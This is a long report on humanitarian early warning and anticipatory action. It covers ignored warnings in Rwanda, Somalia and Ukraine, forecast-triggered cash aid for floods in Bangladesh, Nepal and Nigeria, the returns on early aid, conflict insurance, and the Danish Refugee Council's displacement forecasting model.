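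Dallaire intended to act within 36 hours and asked for guidance on protecting the informant. He admitted some doubts about the man's reliability and did not rule out a trap. The cable went to the Secretary-General's military adviser, who shared it with the heads of the peacekeeping department. Two senior officials responsible for political affairs told the inquiry that they did not see it when it arrived, and the Secretary-General said he saw it only later.

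Headquarters refused to let Dallaire seize the weapons and told him to take the information to Rwanda's president and to the Belgian, French and American ambassadors. According to the U.S. Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The "Genocide Fax"*, the mission had no professional unit to assess intelligence, so it passed the informant's reports to the Belgian military. On 2 February, Dallaire and the mission's civilian head again asked for "determined and selective" operations to deter violence. The museum describes headquarters as passive in response to their repeated requests.

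On 7 April, Rwandan soldiers killed ten Belgian peacekeepers, and Belgium withdrew its contingent. This was one of the most specific parts of the plan the informant had described. On 21 April, the Security Council voted to withdraw most of the remaining force, although the massacres were well under way.

Some researchers doubt that the warnings were as clear as they now seem. Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019), in *(Mis-)identifying Warnings and the Problem of Hindsight Bias*, re-examined the sources earlier writers had cited. They found that most contained no actual warning and were more ambiguous than those writers claimed. Signs of danger are easy to see once the outcome is known. Dobbs (2014), in *The Rwanda "Genocide Fax"*, describes newly released documents that paint a "complex picture" of the informant and his warnings.

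Good Authority's *What did the Clinton administration know about Rwanda*, by a scholar who had moved to Rwanda in 1992, takes the opposite view, arguing that there were ample warnings of violence but governments lacked the will to act on them. Personal memories of that period can also be distorted by hindsight, but Ndiaye's report and Dallaire's cable were written before the genocide.

The events of April are better evidence, because the UN reduced its force even after the killing had removed doubt about the warnings. This suggests that doubt was not the main obstacle. Meyer and colleagues may well be right that few people received a clear warning in January, but a clearer one would probably not have brought more troops. The inquiry concluded that the fundamental failure was a lack of resources and political commitment.

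### Goma, 1994

Three months after the genocide began, a displacement forecast failed because it was far too low. UNHCR's contingency plan was for 50,000 refugees, but about 850,000 Rwandans crossed into Goma and the surrounding area of Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) between 14 and 18 July, as the mainly Tutsi Rwandan Patriotic Front advanced. Around 50,000 refugees died in the first month, mostly of cholera and dysentery.

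*The Joint Evaluation of Emergency Assistance to Rwanda* (1996), which the London research institute ODI wrote for a group of donors, examined what planners could have known. By early June, the Red Cross had found 250,000 internally displaced people around the town of Ruhengeri, near the border. In the first week of July, Oxfam found another 200,000 and estimated that 300,000 more were moving west. The total was 750,000 people, 15 times the planning figure, a week before the crossing.

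The June estimate apparently never reached UNHCR's team in Goma because the team was on poor terms with the local Red Cross office. The UN's humanitarian office in Rwanda was preparing scenarios for several agencies, including one in which large numbers of people fled into Zaire. UNHCR sent key staff to Nairobi to discuss the scenarios, but the meeting ended before participants discussed their implications. UNHCR asked to continue the next day, a Saturday, but the other agencies refused. Nobody sent the final document to UNHCR's team in Goma.

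UNHCR had also moved staff away from Goma. It sent a large emergency team there in April, transferred part of it to Tanzania in early May, and withdrew the rest at the end of June. UNHCR completed the contingency plan in the third week of June, but by mid-July it was not ready to receive even 50,000 people. Its stockpile for 500,000 refugees was in Amsterdam, and Zairian officials had been reluctant to consider a site for a large influx.

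UNHCR disputed parts of this evaluation. In UNHCR's internal review, *Lessons Learned from the Rwanda and Burundi Emergencies*, Sperl (1996) complained that the ODI team had not interviewed key emergency staff and that its findings contained errors. But Sperl agreed that the influx took UNHCR and most other agencies by surprise, and also found that UNHCR had no early-warning function of its own and that no agency was responsible for tracking people displaced inside Rwanda. The two evaluations came from organisations with different interests, so their agreement on these points is fairly strong evidence.

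Two and a half months earlier, almost 200,000 Rwandans had crossed into Ngara, in Tanzania, and the ODI team judged that the response there prevented substantial loss of life. This is not clear evidence that better warning helped, because Sperl attributes much of the success to supplies and knowledge of local transport left from the Burundian refugee emergency there in late 1993, when aid was poor and many people died.

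### Three droughts in Somalia

The Somali droughts are useful to compare because the country had similar warnings three times, and aid came at different speeds. These were also displacement crises, because drought and war together drive many Somalis from their homes.

Two monitoring bodies, the American-funded Famine Early Warning Systems Network and an FAO unit for Somalia, began warning in the second half of 2010 that the rains would probably fail. By March 2011 they were warning of famine in parts of southern Somalia if the next rains failed too. Those rains were poor, and the UN declared a famine on 20 July. Most of the extra money came after the declaration. Francesco Checchi and Courtland Robinson later estimated that about 258,000 people died between October 2010 and April 2012, many of them before the declaration. Nearly 300,000 Somalis fled the country in 2011.

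Aid agencies also faced obstacles besides a lack of money. The armed group al-Shabaab controlled much of the south and had banned the World Food Programme and other agencies. Aid groups also feared prosecution under American counter-terrorism law if supplies reached al-Shabaab. An earlier warning would not have removed these obstacles, but it could have given governments more time to work on them.

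In January 2017 the Famine Early Warning Systems Network warned that famine was possible again. This time donors paid sooner, and by mid-year agencies were helping more than three million people a month with food or cash. No famine followed, but later research estimated that there were about 45,000 more deaths than normal in 2017 and 2018. In 2017 IDMC recorded almost 900,000 movements because of the drought, so for many people the aid came too late, or in the wrong places, to let them stay at home.

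Of these cases, this is probably the best evidence that a warning can bring earlier action, but it doesn't show how much of the change was due to the forecast. Donors also remembered 2011, Somalia had a functioning government that asked for help, and agencies could reach more towns and send cash by mobile phone. The warning mattered partly because donors and agencies were more ready to act on it.

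The UN's emergency fund released $15 million for anticipatory action in Somalia in June 2020 (Wagner and Jaime, 2020, *An Agenda for Expanding Forecast-Based Action to Situations of Conflict*). From late 2020, the rains there failed five times in a row. Yet in early June 2022, after four failed seasons, donors had provided less than a fifth of the money requested in that year's UN appeal. They gave much more in the second half of the year. In September, analysts projected famine in two districts by the end of the year, but famine was never declared.

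The warning may have helped to prevent the famine it projected, since it came while aid was increasing and helped agencies to ask for more, though some people concluded that it had been exaggerated. But famine is a technical threshold, and staying below it does not mean that aid arrived in time. A study for the Somali government, UNICEF and the World Health Organization estimated 43,000 excess deaths in 2022 alone, and the drought had displaced more than a million people by August of that year.

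### Ukraine, 2022

The warning before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine was unusually specific. In early December 2021 American officials told reporters that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops, possibly early in the new year. In The Cipher Brief's *Why correct intelligence often fails*, someone involved at the time recalls that the CIA's director flew to Moscow to deliver the warning in person. The article describes the warning as a success but the policy response as less clear and less urgent. That judgement is about deterrence, and nobody can know whether a stronger response would have stopped the invasion.

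In early February 2022, American officials estimated that a full invasion could drive one to five million refugees out of Ukraine, mainly to Poland. The Danish Refugee Council's Foresight model, which did not account for Russia's preparations, had forecast that fewer than one million Ukrainians would be displaced within the country or abroad.

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and the next day UNHCR announced that it was planning for up to four million refugees. About that many had left by the end of March, and in April the agency raised its figure for the year to 8.3 million. The first figure was the right order of magnitude, but people left much faster than agencies could expand. The World Food Programme had closed its Ukrainian operation in 2018 and had to build a new one during the war. Humanitarian Outcomes, a research group, found that local organisations and volunteers provided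 almost all the aid inside Ukraine in the first six weeks.

Reception abroad went better. A warning plausibly prompted Poland to begin planning for up to a million refugees before the invasion. But millions of people found shelter quickly mainly for reasons that did not depend on knowing the date of the attack: Ukrainians could already enter the EU without a visa, households took them in, and on 4 March the EU agreed to give them temporary protection under a 2001 law.

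Ukraine's government had its own reasons to play down the danger. In late January, President Volodymyr Zelensky complained that talk of imminent war was causing panic and harming the economy. Aid agencies that moved supplies and staff in large numbers would have contradicted the government whose permission they needed.

### Why officials don't act

In an influential 1990s study for the Carnegie Commission on Preventing Deadly Conflict, Alexander George and Jane Holl called this the warning-response problem. They argued that better warning does not necessarily lead to better action, because leaders who take a warning seriously must then make a difficult decision they would prefer to avoid. The CIA's *Review Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases* (2025) similarly distinguishes failures to detect or communicate a threat from failures to act on a warning. Goma belongs mainly to the first type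 and Somalia in 2011 to the second. Dallaire's cable is harder to classify because some officials rejected its main proposal and others did not see it when it arrived.

Officials most often cite doubt as their reason for not acting on a warning. In *Warning Without Response*, Monnier, Benett and colleagues observe that decision-makers usually want more data and more certainty before they act. Doubt clearly mattered before the invasion of Ukraine, when several European governments saw the Russian troops but did not believe that Russia would attack. It explains less in Somalia, where the forecasts became firmer for almost a year before most of the money came, and very little in Rwanda after 7 April.

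The downsides of acting early are also easier to see than the benefits. Wagner and Jaime write that some governments fear wasting scarce money on a forecast that proves wrong, while successful early action brings a small reward that is hard to measure. An official who sends tents to a border has to explain the expense if no refugees arrive, but is less likely to have to explain waiting, since everyone else has usually waited too. Sending peacekeepers also risks casualties. The ODI evaluation lists the deaths of American soldiers in Mogadishu in October 1993 among the reasons for the weak response in Rwanda.

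Large estimates of the benefits of prevention have not changed this much. Monnier and colleagues cite an IMF paper estimating that each dollar spent on preventing conflict returns $26 to $75 in countries where conflict has not yet broken out. These figures are averages that depend on assumptions about how well prevention works. A minister can't use them to decide which country to spend the money in, and most of the people who benefit are not the minister's voters.

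Blame can also encourage action. Critics attacked donors for their delay in Somalia in 2011, and donors who waited in 2017 risked the same criticism. That risk may have encouraged action as much as any improvement in the forecasts did, but its effect seems to have faded by early 2022.

Sovereignty was an obstacle in every case. Rwanda's president denied that killings were being planned when a UN envoy raised the matter in December 1993. Zairian officials would not plan for a large influx, al-Shabaab kept agencies out, and Zelensky wanted people to stay calm. Host governments may also fear that preparations will make refugees stay. Tanzania was reluctant to see investment in a lasting water supply in Ngara because it would suggest that the refugees would be there for a long time. An agency that wants to prepare near a border therefore often has to persuade the host government as well as its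 donors.

Other crises can take up money and personnel even when nobody doubts the warning. In September 1993 the Secretary-General told a Rwandan delegation that Somalia and Bosnia already required enormous numbers of troops. UNHCR's team left Goma partly because refugees had arrived in Ngara, and in 2022 Somalia's appeal competed with Ukraine's for funding. These limits are real, and giving priority to people already in need is not always a mistake. But competing crises cannot explain why donors who say they have no money for preparation find so much more a few weeks later.

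Donors paid after the refugee influx into Goma, when television showed the cholera epidemic. International spending on the Rwandan emergency reached about $1.4 billion between April and December 1994. The ODI evaluation found that donors were too cautious about paying for likely events but spent freely once the need was obvious, by which time the response often required expensive airlifts. It describes cases where spending on preparation would have saved many lives, but donors were reluctant to pay or agencies assumed they would be. In Somalia in 2011, donors were again too cautious until famine was declared, then spent freely.

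Of these explanations, late funding and the politics of access fit the most cases. Both can persist when the forecast is good, so a more accurate model would not have removed them. Doubt about the forecast matters most in the weeks before a new war, which is also when conflict models perform worst.

### When ignoring a warning is reasonable

Many researchers assume that the warnings were good and that the officials who received them were at fault. Christoph Meyer, interviewed for King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019), asks whether researchers have exaggerated the quality of warnings and underestimated how hard it is to know whom to believe. Officials hear from diplomats, intelligence analysts, journalists and aid groups, who often disagree.

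Meyer, De Franco and Otto, in *Warning about War*, compare how three states and three international organisations handled warnings about Rwanda, Darfur, Georgia and Ukraine in 2014. Their opening chapter, *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts*, treats the gap between warning and response as a problem of persuasion. A persuasive warning has to make clear what is likely to happen, why it matters to the person receiving it, and what that person can do.

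By that standard, many warnings are poor. A statement that tensions are rising in a region gives a minister nothing to decide. A risk score from VIEWS is more precise, but it doesn't include a recommended response. Dallaire's cable was better than most because it described a plan, named a threat to UN troops and proposed an operation. But a busy official would not have known from its title, "Request for Protection for Informant", that it concerned the possible extermination of Kigali's Tutsi.

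A government may also receive more warnings than it can act on. Suppose a ministry receives 60 warnings a year, 12 of which are right, and has the money and staff to act on six. If it chose at random, it would on average act on about one of the 12 correct warnings and ignore about 11. Even if all six it chose were right, it would ignore six others that were also right. An inquiry into any of those six crises would find that officials had received a correct warning and had not acted on it.

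More warnings would make this worse unless the ministry could also act more often. In 1994, the UN's inter-agency early-warning meetings covered 10 to 20 actual and imminent emergencies at a time, and the ODI team judged the meetings too distant from events to be operationally useful. A government that reacts to every alarm can do harm by spending money needed for another crisis or by sending troops where they make matters worse. Nobody has good figures on whether governments overreact or underreact more often.

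In *How to warn*, Meyer and Otto (2016) urge those who warn to get to know the people who will receive the warning, and to adapt its content and timing to them. They add that an organisation that cannot offer credible advice on what to do should concentrate on reliable reporting, because weak recommendations can damage its credibility. This is good advice for a forecasting team with a small staff and no aid budget, but it will not help much if the recipient already believes the warning and has decided not to pay for a response.

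These objections show that an ignored warning is not enough to prove negligence. To judge an official fairly, an inquiry would need to examine all the warnings the official received in the same period, including the false ones, and compare the official's response to each. None of the inquiries described here did this systematically.

It is easier to tell whether warnings change decisions if agencies record those decisions as they make them. An agency could give each warning a date, a probability and a proposed action, and require someone to record a decision within a fixed time, even if the decision was to wait. After a few years it could see whether it had acted more often on the warnings that proved right, and whether it had usually waited because of doubts about the forecast, lack of access or lack of money. Some agencies also agree beforehand on a trigger that releases funds automatically,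 which makes delay after a warning less likely.

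## How a forecast releases aid, and what trials of early aid found

Officials who have to decide after each warning whether to spend money often wait. Anticipatory action, which is aid given after a forecast but before the harm begins or peaks, avoids this delay because officials decide in advance which forecast will release the money. Aid agencies have used it mostly for floods, storms and droughts. Trials show fairly convincingly that cash given around the time of a flood helps poor families, but there is much less evidence that it helps them more than the same cash given a few weeks later. Whether earlier cash helps more matters in war, because an agency that waits until people are fleeing avoids most false alarms.

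### A trigger, a plan and money

Agencies need three things in place before a forecast can release aid, according to the World Food Programme (WFP) annual report *Anticipatory Action Year in Focus 2024* (2025): a trigger, a plan and money promised in advance. The trigger is a rule for when to act, such as when the forecast flow at a certain point on a river exceeds a certain level. The plan lists who will get help, what they will get and who will deliver it. A fund pays out the promised money as soon as the forecast meets the rule.

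Once a forecast meets the rule for releasing aid money, an official who doubts the forecast can no longer delay the money by asking for more data. The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) is the largest source of money released this way. In October 2025, its plan for storms in Cuba took effect four minutes after the forecast for Hurricane Melissa met the rule, five days before the storm made landfall (CERF, 2025).

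Some plans have two triggers, one to start preparations and a later one to release money, so that an early false alarm wastes little. *The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes the two used for the Jamuna River in Bangladesh in 2020. On 4 July, forecasters put the chance of a one-in-five-year flood at more than 50 per cent, which started phone calls to check families' details. A week later, a five-day forecast predicted that the water would rise 0.85 metres above the government's danger level. That released the money, and the World Food Programme sent the first payments three days later.

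Officials have to choose the threshold for releasing money. The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) supports plans for shocks that happen about once every three to five years. If the threshold is too high, a bad flood just below it releases nothing, but if it is too low, a moderate flood may use up the money before a worse one comes. In mid-November 2025, 11 of the fund's 25 plans had no CERF money left.

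### Nigeria, September 2025

Floods displaced more than 700,000 people in Nigeria in 2024. In July 2025 the government and UN agencies agreed on a flood plan for the Benue River in Adamawa State, in the north-east. According to WFP's *Anticipatory Action to Mitigate the Impact of Flooding in Nigeria* (2025), the plan is triggered when the Global Flood Awareness System, a European forecasting service, predicts a flow of at least 3,132 cubic metres a second at Wuroboki within five days.

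The forecast passed that level in early September and released $7 million, $5 million from CERF and $2 million from the Nigeria Humanitarian Fund. Within 72 hours WFP was sending families 208,182 naira each (about $135), its estimate of a six-person household's minimum expenses. Other agencies provided water, shelter and health care. According to *Nigeria's National After-Activation Review* (2025) from Anticipation Hub, a network of organisations that work on early aid, about 350,000 people received some help, or one for every $20 released, and more than 140,000 of them received cash. Warnings reached over 400,000 people, and vets vaccinated and dewormed more than 288,000 animals.

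Sources disagree on how many people received WFP's cash. One WFP document gives 73,370, WFP (2025) gives at least 77,272, and Anticipation Hub gives more than 83,500. The lower counts seem more likely because CERF gave WFP $1.75 million, and paying $135 for every six people would have cost about $1.9 million at the highest count.

The lead time is also unclear. The forecast covered the next five days, but the same WFP document says the framework specified 14 to 20 days. With five days' notice, a family paid on the third day would have had about two days before the river reached the forecast level, long enough to buy food and move animals but not to repair an embankment.

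The flood then came as forecast, according to ReliefWeb's *Nigeria*, a summary of a November review workshop. Participants wanted more supplies in place before the season, a single method for choosing recipients, and triggers at several levels. The plan covered only four local government areas, while floods hit 112 across the region, according to WFP, which had no spare money or food stocks to respond if the flooding got worse. The workshop showed that agencies could deliver cash quickly. But it was a discussion among the people involved, not a trial, so it could not measure how much better off recipients were than families who got nothing.

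### How much money there is

By mid-November 2025, CERF had committed $124.7 million to its 25 plans, in 20 countries, and had paid out $147 million since 2020. If each plan pays once every three to five years, the fund should pay about $25 million to $42 million in an average year, and it had paid $38 million so far in 2025. It can therefore promise more than it holds in cash, as long as too many disasters don't strike in the same year. CERF is looking into insurance against such a year, partly because it expected its income to fall to about $410 million in 2025, the lowest in a decade.

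The Red Cross and Red Crescent movement's Disaster Response Emergency Fund pays for plans drawn up by national societies. That fund and the Start Fund, which serves aid charities, have also added money to CERF's plans in Bangladesh, Fiji and the Philippines.

Early aid is a very small part of humanitarian aid. Development Initiatives' *Falling short?* puts the money available to active plans at 0.4 per cent of international humanitarian aid in 2022 and 0.7 per cent in 2023. The share was also about 0.7 per cent in 2024, when $248 million was set aside (Anticipation Hub, *Anticipatory Action in 2024*) and total humanitarian funding was $37 billion (Devex, *How humanitarian funding collapsed in 2025*). But agencies released only $110.7 million of early aid in 2024, or 0.3 per cent of the total, down from $198 million in 2023. ALNAP's *Global Humanitarian Assistance Report 2025* describes "stagnation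 and reversal" in this and other reforms.

Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025* (2026) reports that agencies put plans for early aid into effect 146 times that year and released almost $120 million, 8 per cent more than in 2024. The share of humanitarian funding released as early aid doubled to about 0.6 per cent, mainly because total funding fell by 45 per cent to $20.5 billion. That total comes from a UN overview published before the year's accounts were complete, so the true share is probably a little lower.

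Donors and aid organisations have set a target of at least 5 per cent by 2026. At 2025 funding levels, that would be about $1 billion, more than eight times what agencies released that year.

### Early cash compared with no cash

Researchers have tested early aid in two ways, by comparing it with no aid and by comparing it with the same aid given later. Supporters often use evidence from the first comparison to argue that timing matters, but only the second can show this. These are the main flood studies:

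| Study | Households surveyed | Early cash | Comparison group | Random? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh 2020 | 9,038 | Mostly in the days before the peak | No cash | No |
| Nepal 2022 | 2,212 | From two days after the peak | Same cash about six weeks after the peak | Yes |
| Bangladesh 2024 | 4,721 | From two days before the peak | Same cash one or two months after the peak | Yes |

In July 2020 WFP sent 4,500 taka each, about two weeks' food spending, to 23,434 poor households along the Jamuna. It had time to hire only one mobile-money company, bKash, so families on its lists without a working bKash account received nothing. Pople and colleagues used these families as the comparison group. They surveyed both groups by phone 10 to 12 weeks later, before the usual relief would have arrived (relief cash took 100 days after the 2019 floods).

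Among recipients, 84 per cent of children had eaten three meals the day before, compared with 80 per cent in the comparison group. Recipients also rated their lives 0.38 points higher on a ten-point scale than the comparison group, which averaged 2. In a later survey, recipients were 62 per cent less likely to recall that an adult had gone a day without food during the flood. But Pople and colleagues found no clear effect on how well adults were eating by the time of the first survey, how much families borrowed or whether relatives sent them money.

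The cash also seems to have helped people leave. About 33 per cent of recipients evacuated family members before the peak, compared with 30 per cent of non-recipients, and 21 per cent moved livestock, compared with 17 per cent. Since evacuations count as movements, early aid may slightly increase displacement while making it safer, so a fall in movements would be a poor measure of such a programme's success.

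WFP did not choose recipients at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Recipients had slightly more schooling. When Pople and colleagues looked only at people with no schooling, the effects on food and life satisfaction remained, but those on preparation and lost assets were no longer statistically significant, partly because the sample was half the size.

WFP paid some families on 30 July, after the water had peaked in most places. These families also lost fewer assets than the comparison group, and the difference was at least as large as for families paid on 14 July. Cash that arrives after the peak can't pay for moving animals beforehand, but it may have helped keep them alive afterward. Families with working accounts may also have been a little better off to begin with. Either way, the study is much stronger evidence that cash helps than that it has to arrive before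 the flood.

### Early cash compared with later cash

In the best test of timing, *Fast Action for Floods*, Christian, Dunsch and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 138 villages in Nepal and 300 in Bangladesh to receive cash either within days of a flood or later. All the villages had the same warning, and early and late recipients got the same amount, $115 in Nepal and $41 in Bangladesh.

In the first survey, a few weeks after the flood, families with early cash scored 2.4 per cent higher on a measure of diet. They were 4.2 percentage points more likely to have an acceptable diet, mostly because more of them ate meat. They also showed fewer signs of anxiety and depression and were more satisfied with their lives. Bangladesh was the only country where the researchers asked about borrowing and saving, and families with early cash there had borrowed less and saved more.

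The other villages had received nothing at that point, so this again compares cash with no cash. In the second survey, after the later payments, Christian and colleagues found no difference in diet or well-being between the groups. They also found no effect on migration, assets or earnings outside farming. They found no difference in the third survey either.

Christian and colleagues conclude that early cash is better overall because its recipients were better off at first and no worse off later. That conclusion depends on why the groups became equal. If the early cash had stopped helping by the second survey and the later cash had just started, the late group should have been ahead. In Bangladesh, the early cash was still helping at that point. The early group, paid about six weeks before the survey, was eating better than villages still waiting for their money and at least as well as the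 group paid two weeks before. The evidence from Nepal is weaker because the second survey came about six weeks after the late payment and could have missed a short gain in that group.

Faster aid therefore gave families a month or more of slightly better food and less distress. This is worth having when it costs nothing extra, but so far there is no sign that it leaves families permanently better off. The benefit over normal practice may be larger than in the trial, because WFP's flood relief often takes two to three months and the late groups in the main comparison waited only four to six weeks.

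The design also removed two advantages of waiting. An agency that waits avoids sending aid for floods that never come, but the researchers studied only floods that happened. It can also choose the families whose homes flooded, whereas WFP chose both groups of recipients before the water came. In Nepal, almost all the "early" cash arrived after the flood peaked, so it was fast relief rather than anticipatory action.

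Christian and colleagues cite earlier trials in Nigeria and Niger as having similar results. The Niger trial, described in *The Earlier the Better?* (Pople, Premand and colleagues, 2025), tested cash aid for drought. Satellite data triggered payments to some families before the lean season, the hungry months before the harvest, while others were paid during it as usual. The best time to pay is not obvious, because families may need more food when they are working hardest in the fields. According to the team's slides on the trial, *Le plus tôt, le mieux?*, the early payments tended to have the larger effect.

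Concern Worldwide's *Evidence from a cash transfer project in Niger* describes another study, which tested whether starting cash payments two months earlier would reduce acute malnutrition among young children. Families had more secure access to food for a while, but there was no evidence that fewer children were malnourished. Food insecurity is only one cause of malnutrition, and disease, for example, can keep a child underweight even when the family has enough to eat.

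Anticipation Hub's *Building the evidence for anticipatory action* summarises two broader reviews, which found that early aid consistently improved food security. One of them found no study that followed families for more than six months. There was also little research on migration and displacement, so the trials provide almost no direct evidence on whether early aid changes who flees.

### Does a dollar now save several later?

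Aid agencies often say that a dollar of early aid saves seven. The figure comes from FAO, whose chief economist, Torero Cullen, in *FSFC*, gives a return of about 7 to 1 for anticipatory action and 3 to 1 for rapid relief. The 7 compares early aid with no aid. To find the benefit of acting early, one has to divide it by the 3, which gives about 2.3. Estimates that compare early and later aid directly are lower still:

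| Estimated return | What it compares |
|---|---|
| 7 to 1 | Early aid with no aid (FAO) |
| 2.3 to 1 | Early aid with rapid relief (from FAO's two figures) |
| 1.5–2 to 1 | Early aid with relief after the shock (studies in the reviews) |
| 1.23–1.38 to 1 | Early aid with relief after the shock (WFP, drought in southern Africa) |

The studies in the reviews calculated their returns in different ways, so 1.5 to 2 is only a rough guide. The figures in the last row come from Lesotho, Madagascar and Mozambique. In one part of its report, WFP estimates that $1 of early aid does as much good as $1.23 or $1.28 of later aid. In another part, it gives a figure of up to $1.38.

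An advantage of this size can easily disappear if there are false alarms. Let R be the good that a dollar of early aid does when the disaster comes, divided by the good that a dollar of later aid does. If aid sent after a false alarm does no good at all, early aid does more good per dollar only when

precision > 1 / R

At least 78 per cent of the warnings have to be right if R is 1.28, and at least half if R is 2. This test is stricter than the cost-loss rule because it compares acting early with helping after the disaster, while the cost-loss rule compares acting with doing nothing.

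The test is too strict for cash, because money helps a very poor family even if there is no flood. Tents and evacuations have much less value in that case. If cash sent after a false alarm does half as much good as cash sent after a disaster, the precision required at an R of 1.28 falls from 78 to 64 per cent.

The claims about preventing war are larger, and they depend on even weaker evidence. The estimate mentioned earlier, that a dollar spent on prevention returns $26 to $75, comes from an IMF paper by Mueller, Rauh and co-authors. A simple version of such a calculation is

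return per dollar = p × e × L / C

where p is the chance of war, e is the share of wars that the spending prevents, L is the loss from a war and C is the cost of prevention. Suppose a country has a 2 per cent chance of a war that would cost it $50 billion, and prevention costs $20 million. If this prevents one war in ten, the return is $5 per dollar. If it prevents one in 100, the return is 50 cents and the money would be better spent elsewhere.

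Past wars give some idea of p and L, although L depends heavily on how long the economic damage is assumed to last. There is far less evidence on e, because nobody can count the wars that were prevented. The high returns are plausible, since wars are so expensive that even a small effect would pay for a cheap programme. But these returns come from preventing war, so they cannot justify spending on tents, which have no such effect.

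### What carries over from weather to war

Almost 40 per cent of activations of anticipatory action in 2024 were in fragile and conflict-affected countries, according to ReliefWeb. But CERF's 25 plans are for floods, droughts, tropical cyclones and cholera, and none is triggered by war.

The payment systems, contracts and promised funds could work for either floods or conflict. Cash should also help a family that is fleeing, as long as shops are open and the phone network works. The trigger is much harder to transfer, because forecasters can measure the water upstream before a flood on the Benue arrives, but they have no similar way to detect a commander's decision to attack.

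When EconAI set its model to catch three-quarters of new displacement crises, only 19 per cent of its warnings were right. At that precision, early aid would have to do about five times as much good per dollar as later aid to break even, or about three times as much if aid after a false alarm was half as useful as later aid. None of the direct comparisons in the table shows an advantage close to either figure. The advantage may be larger in war, but no trial has measured it. Once fighting begins, roads close and aid workers lose access, so later aid may be worth much less or may not arrive at all.

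Getting governments to agree is another obstacle. Nigeria's government helped write the flood plan, and the vice-president's office convened the review, but few governments would sign a plan that pays out when a model predicts they are about to lose control of a province. In a war, a list of families due to receive cash could also put them in danger from armed groups.

A more promising approach is to wait for the fighting and then forecast its consequences. CERF's cholera plan for the Democratic Republic of the Congo released $750,000 in North Kivu in March 2025, about two months after M23 took Goma, and agencies could use the plan without having predicted the offensive. People who flee take time to reach a border or a camp, so a plan triggered by fighting could still deliver aid before most of them arrive. It would give less notice than a plan triggered by a forecast of war, but would have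 far fewer false alarms.

### Insurance against war

FAO's planned facility, Financing for Shock-Driven Food Crises, is meant to cover 22 threats, including conflict, political risk, drought and locusts. According to Torero Cullen, cash would cover events that happen about once every 25 years or more often, and parametric insurance would cover rarer ones. Parametric insurance pays when an index passes a set level, without a damage assessment. For Haiti, for example, that level is 500,000 people exposed to a hurricane of category 3 or above.

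Torero Cullen writes that $53 million can "leverage" up to $745 million of insurance cover for events that happen once in 25 to 100 years, at a premium of 7.11 per cent. An event that happens once in 25 years has a 4 per cent chance of happening in any year, so even if each one led to a full payout, payouts would average about $30 million a year. If the $53 million is a yearly premium, the facility would pay far more in premiums than it received in payouts. The insurance wouldn't multiply the aid budget, but it may still be worth buying because it would provide a large sum in a terrible year.

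FAO turned to the VIEWS team for the conflict part. In July 2025, PRIO signed an extended contract to work on the science behind the facility and the first stages of a conflict index. The contract also covered adding VIEWS forecasts to a "situation room" where FAO would monitor risks to food.

G7 leaders backed the facility in 2024, but in February 2026 PRIO reported that it had not launched and was still in research and development. FAO does not appear to have announced a payout for conflict since then. By contrast, both Torero Cullen and the Global Donor Platform for Rural Development's *Turning risk into response* describe the facility as if it were already running.

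The main danger with an index is that its payouts may not match the damage, which insurers call basis risk. Hurricane Melissa caused disastrous flooding in Haiti in October 2025, but its strongest winds struck Jamaica and Cuba. The wind index would probably have paid Haiti nothing. CERF's plan for the country, which also uses rainfall forecasts, paid $4 million.

A conflict index could fail to trigger payments before an offensive or keep triggering them after a truce. Before the January 2025 offensive, VIEWS apparently forecast almost no deaths around Goma, so an index based on that forecast would not have triggered a payment. An index that assumed no change would have kept triggering payments for Ethiopia in 2023, after the truce. FAO could use recorded deaths instead of forecasts, but the money would then come later, and payment would depend on someone being able to count the dead, which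 a government can prevent by cutting off the internet and keeping journalists out.

The data also cover too few years to set the threshold well. Uppsala's records of deaths in organised violence begin in 1989, so a war large enough to occur only once in 25 years would appear only once or twice in a country's data. An insurer is likely to charge extra for that uncertainty.

The price of the insurance alone doesn't show whether it pays out in the right crises. Suppose conflict causes a severe food crisis in 4 of every 100 country-years, and the index also triggers a payout in 4, but only 2 of them are the same. Half the payouts would go to countries without a crisis, and half the crises would get nothing. The insurer would have no reason to object, because it would pay out as often as it expected to. FAO would have to check the index against past food crises itself and publish the missed crises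 and false payouts before donors paid a premium.

The facility's design includes separate cash for crises the rules don't foresee, which could help countries that the index misses. But someone would have to decide when to release that cash, and could again decide to wait.

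## What happened when aid was planned around displacement forecasts

Aid agencies have rarely used displacement forecasts to decide when to start aid. Of 47 anticipatory action plans reported worldwide for 2023, only one dealt with population movement. The Danish Refugee Council has done the most, with a forecasting model for small areas and two pilot projects in 2024. In South Sudan, it acted on a forecast and reported that fewer people fled, but the evidence is too weak to show that the forecast was right or that the aid reduced displacement.

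### A model for provinces and districts

Agencies cannot use Foresight's national totals to decide which district to prepare, so in 2020 the council began work on a second model, AHEAD (Anticipatory Humanitarian Action for Displacement). *Pushing the boundaries of anticipatory action using machine learning* (Kjærum and Madsen, 2025) describes how AHEAD forecasts the number of internally displaced people in a province or district three to four months ahead. The Sahel version covers the region where Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger meet. Its main inputs are conflict, food insecurity, vegetation health and the share of people who are underweight.

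The model estimates the monthly change in the number of displaced people in an area from conditions there and in neighbouring areas, because most people do not flee far. Counts in the region are irregular, so the model also estimates the missing months. It allows for the many counts that exactly repeat the previous figure, probably because nobody had counted again. A more doubtful assumption is that the same conditions displace people in the same way in every place and year.

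To test the model, Kjærum and Madsen trained it on the data before each of seven past dates and forecast displacement four months after each date in the 45 provinces of Burkina Faso. The average error over these 315 forecasts was 15 per cent. Forecasting no change gave an average error of 21 per cent, as did continuing the trend of the previous 24 months. The model therefore had a skill of 0.29 against both of these sensible benchmarks, which is a good result. But the forecasts cover only seven dates in one country's war, so they are much weaker evidence than forecasts of 315 separate crises would be.

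As with Foresight, errors were larger when displacement rose sharply. In the quarter of cases with the steepest percentage rises, all above 35 per cent, the average error was 34 per cent. A no-change forecast would have been at least 26 per cent too low in each, so it is unclear how much the model helped in these cases.

A plan for early aid needs a threshold for deciding whether to act. If the council had acted whenever the model forecast at least 1,200 more displaced people, it would have made the right choice 69 per cent of the time. It would have missed a rise of that size in 17 per cent of cases, and acted when no such rise followed in 14 per cent. The threshold is small compared with the model's errors. Burkina Faso had an average of about 47,000 displaced people per province at the last official count, so an error of 15 per cent would be about 7,000 people.

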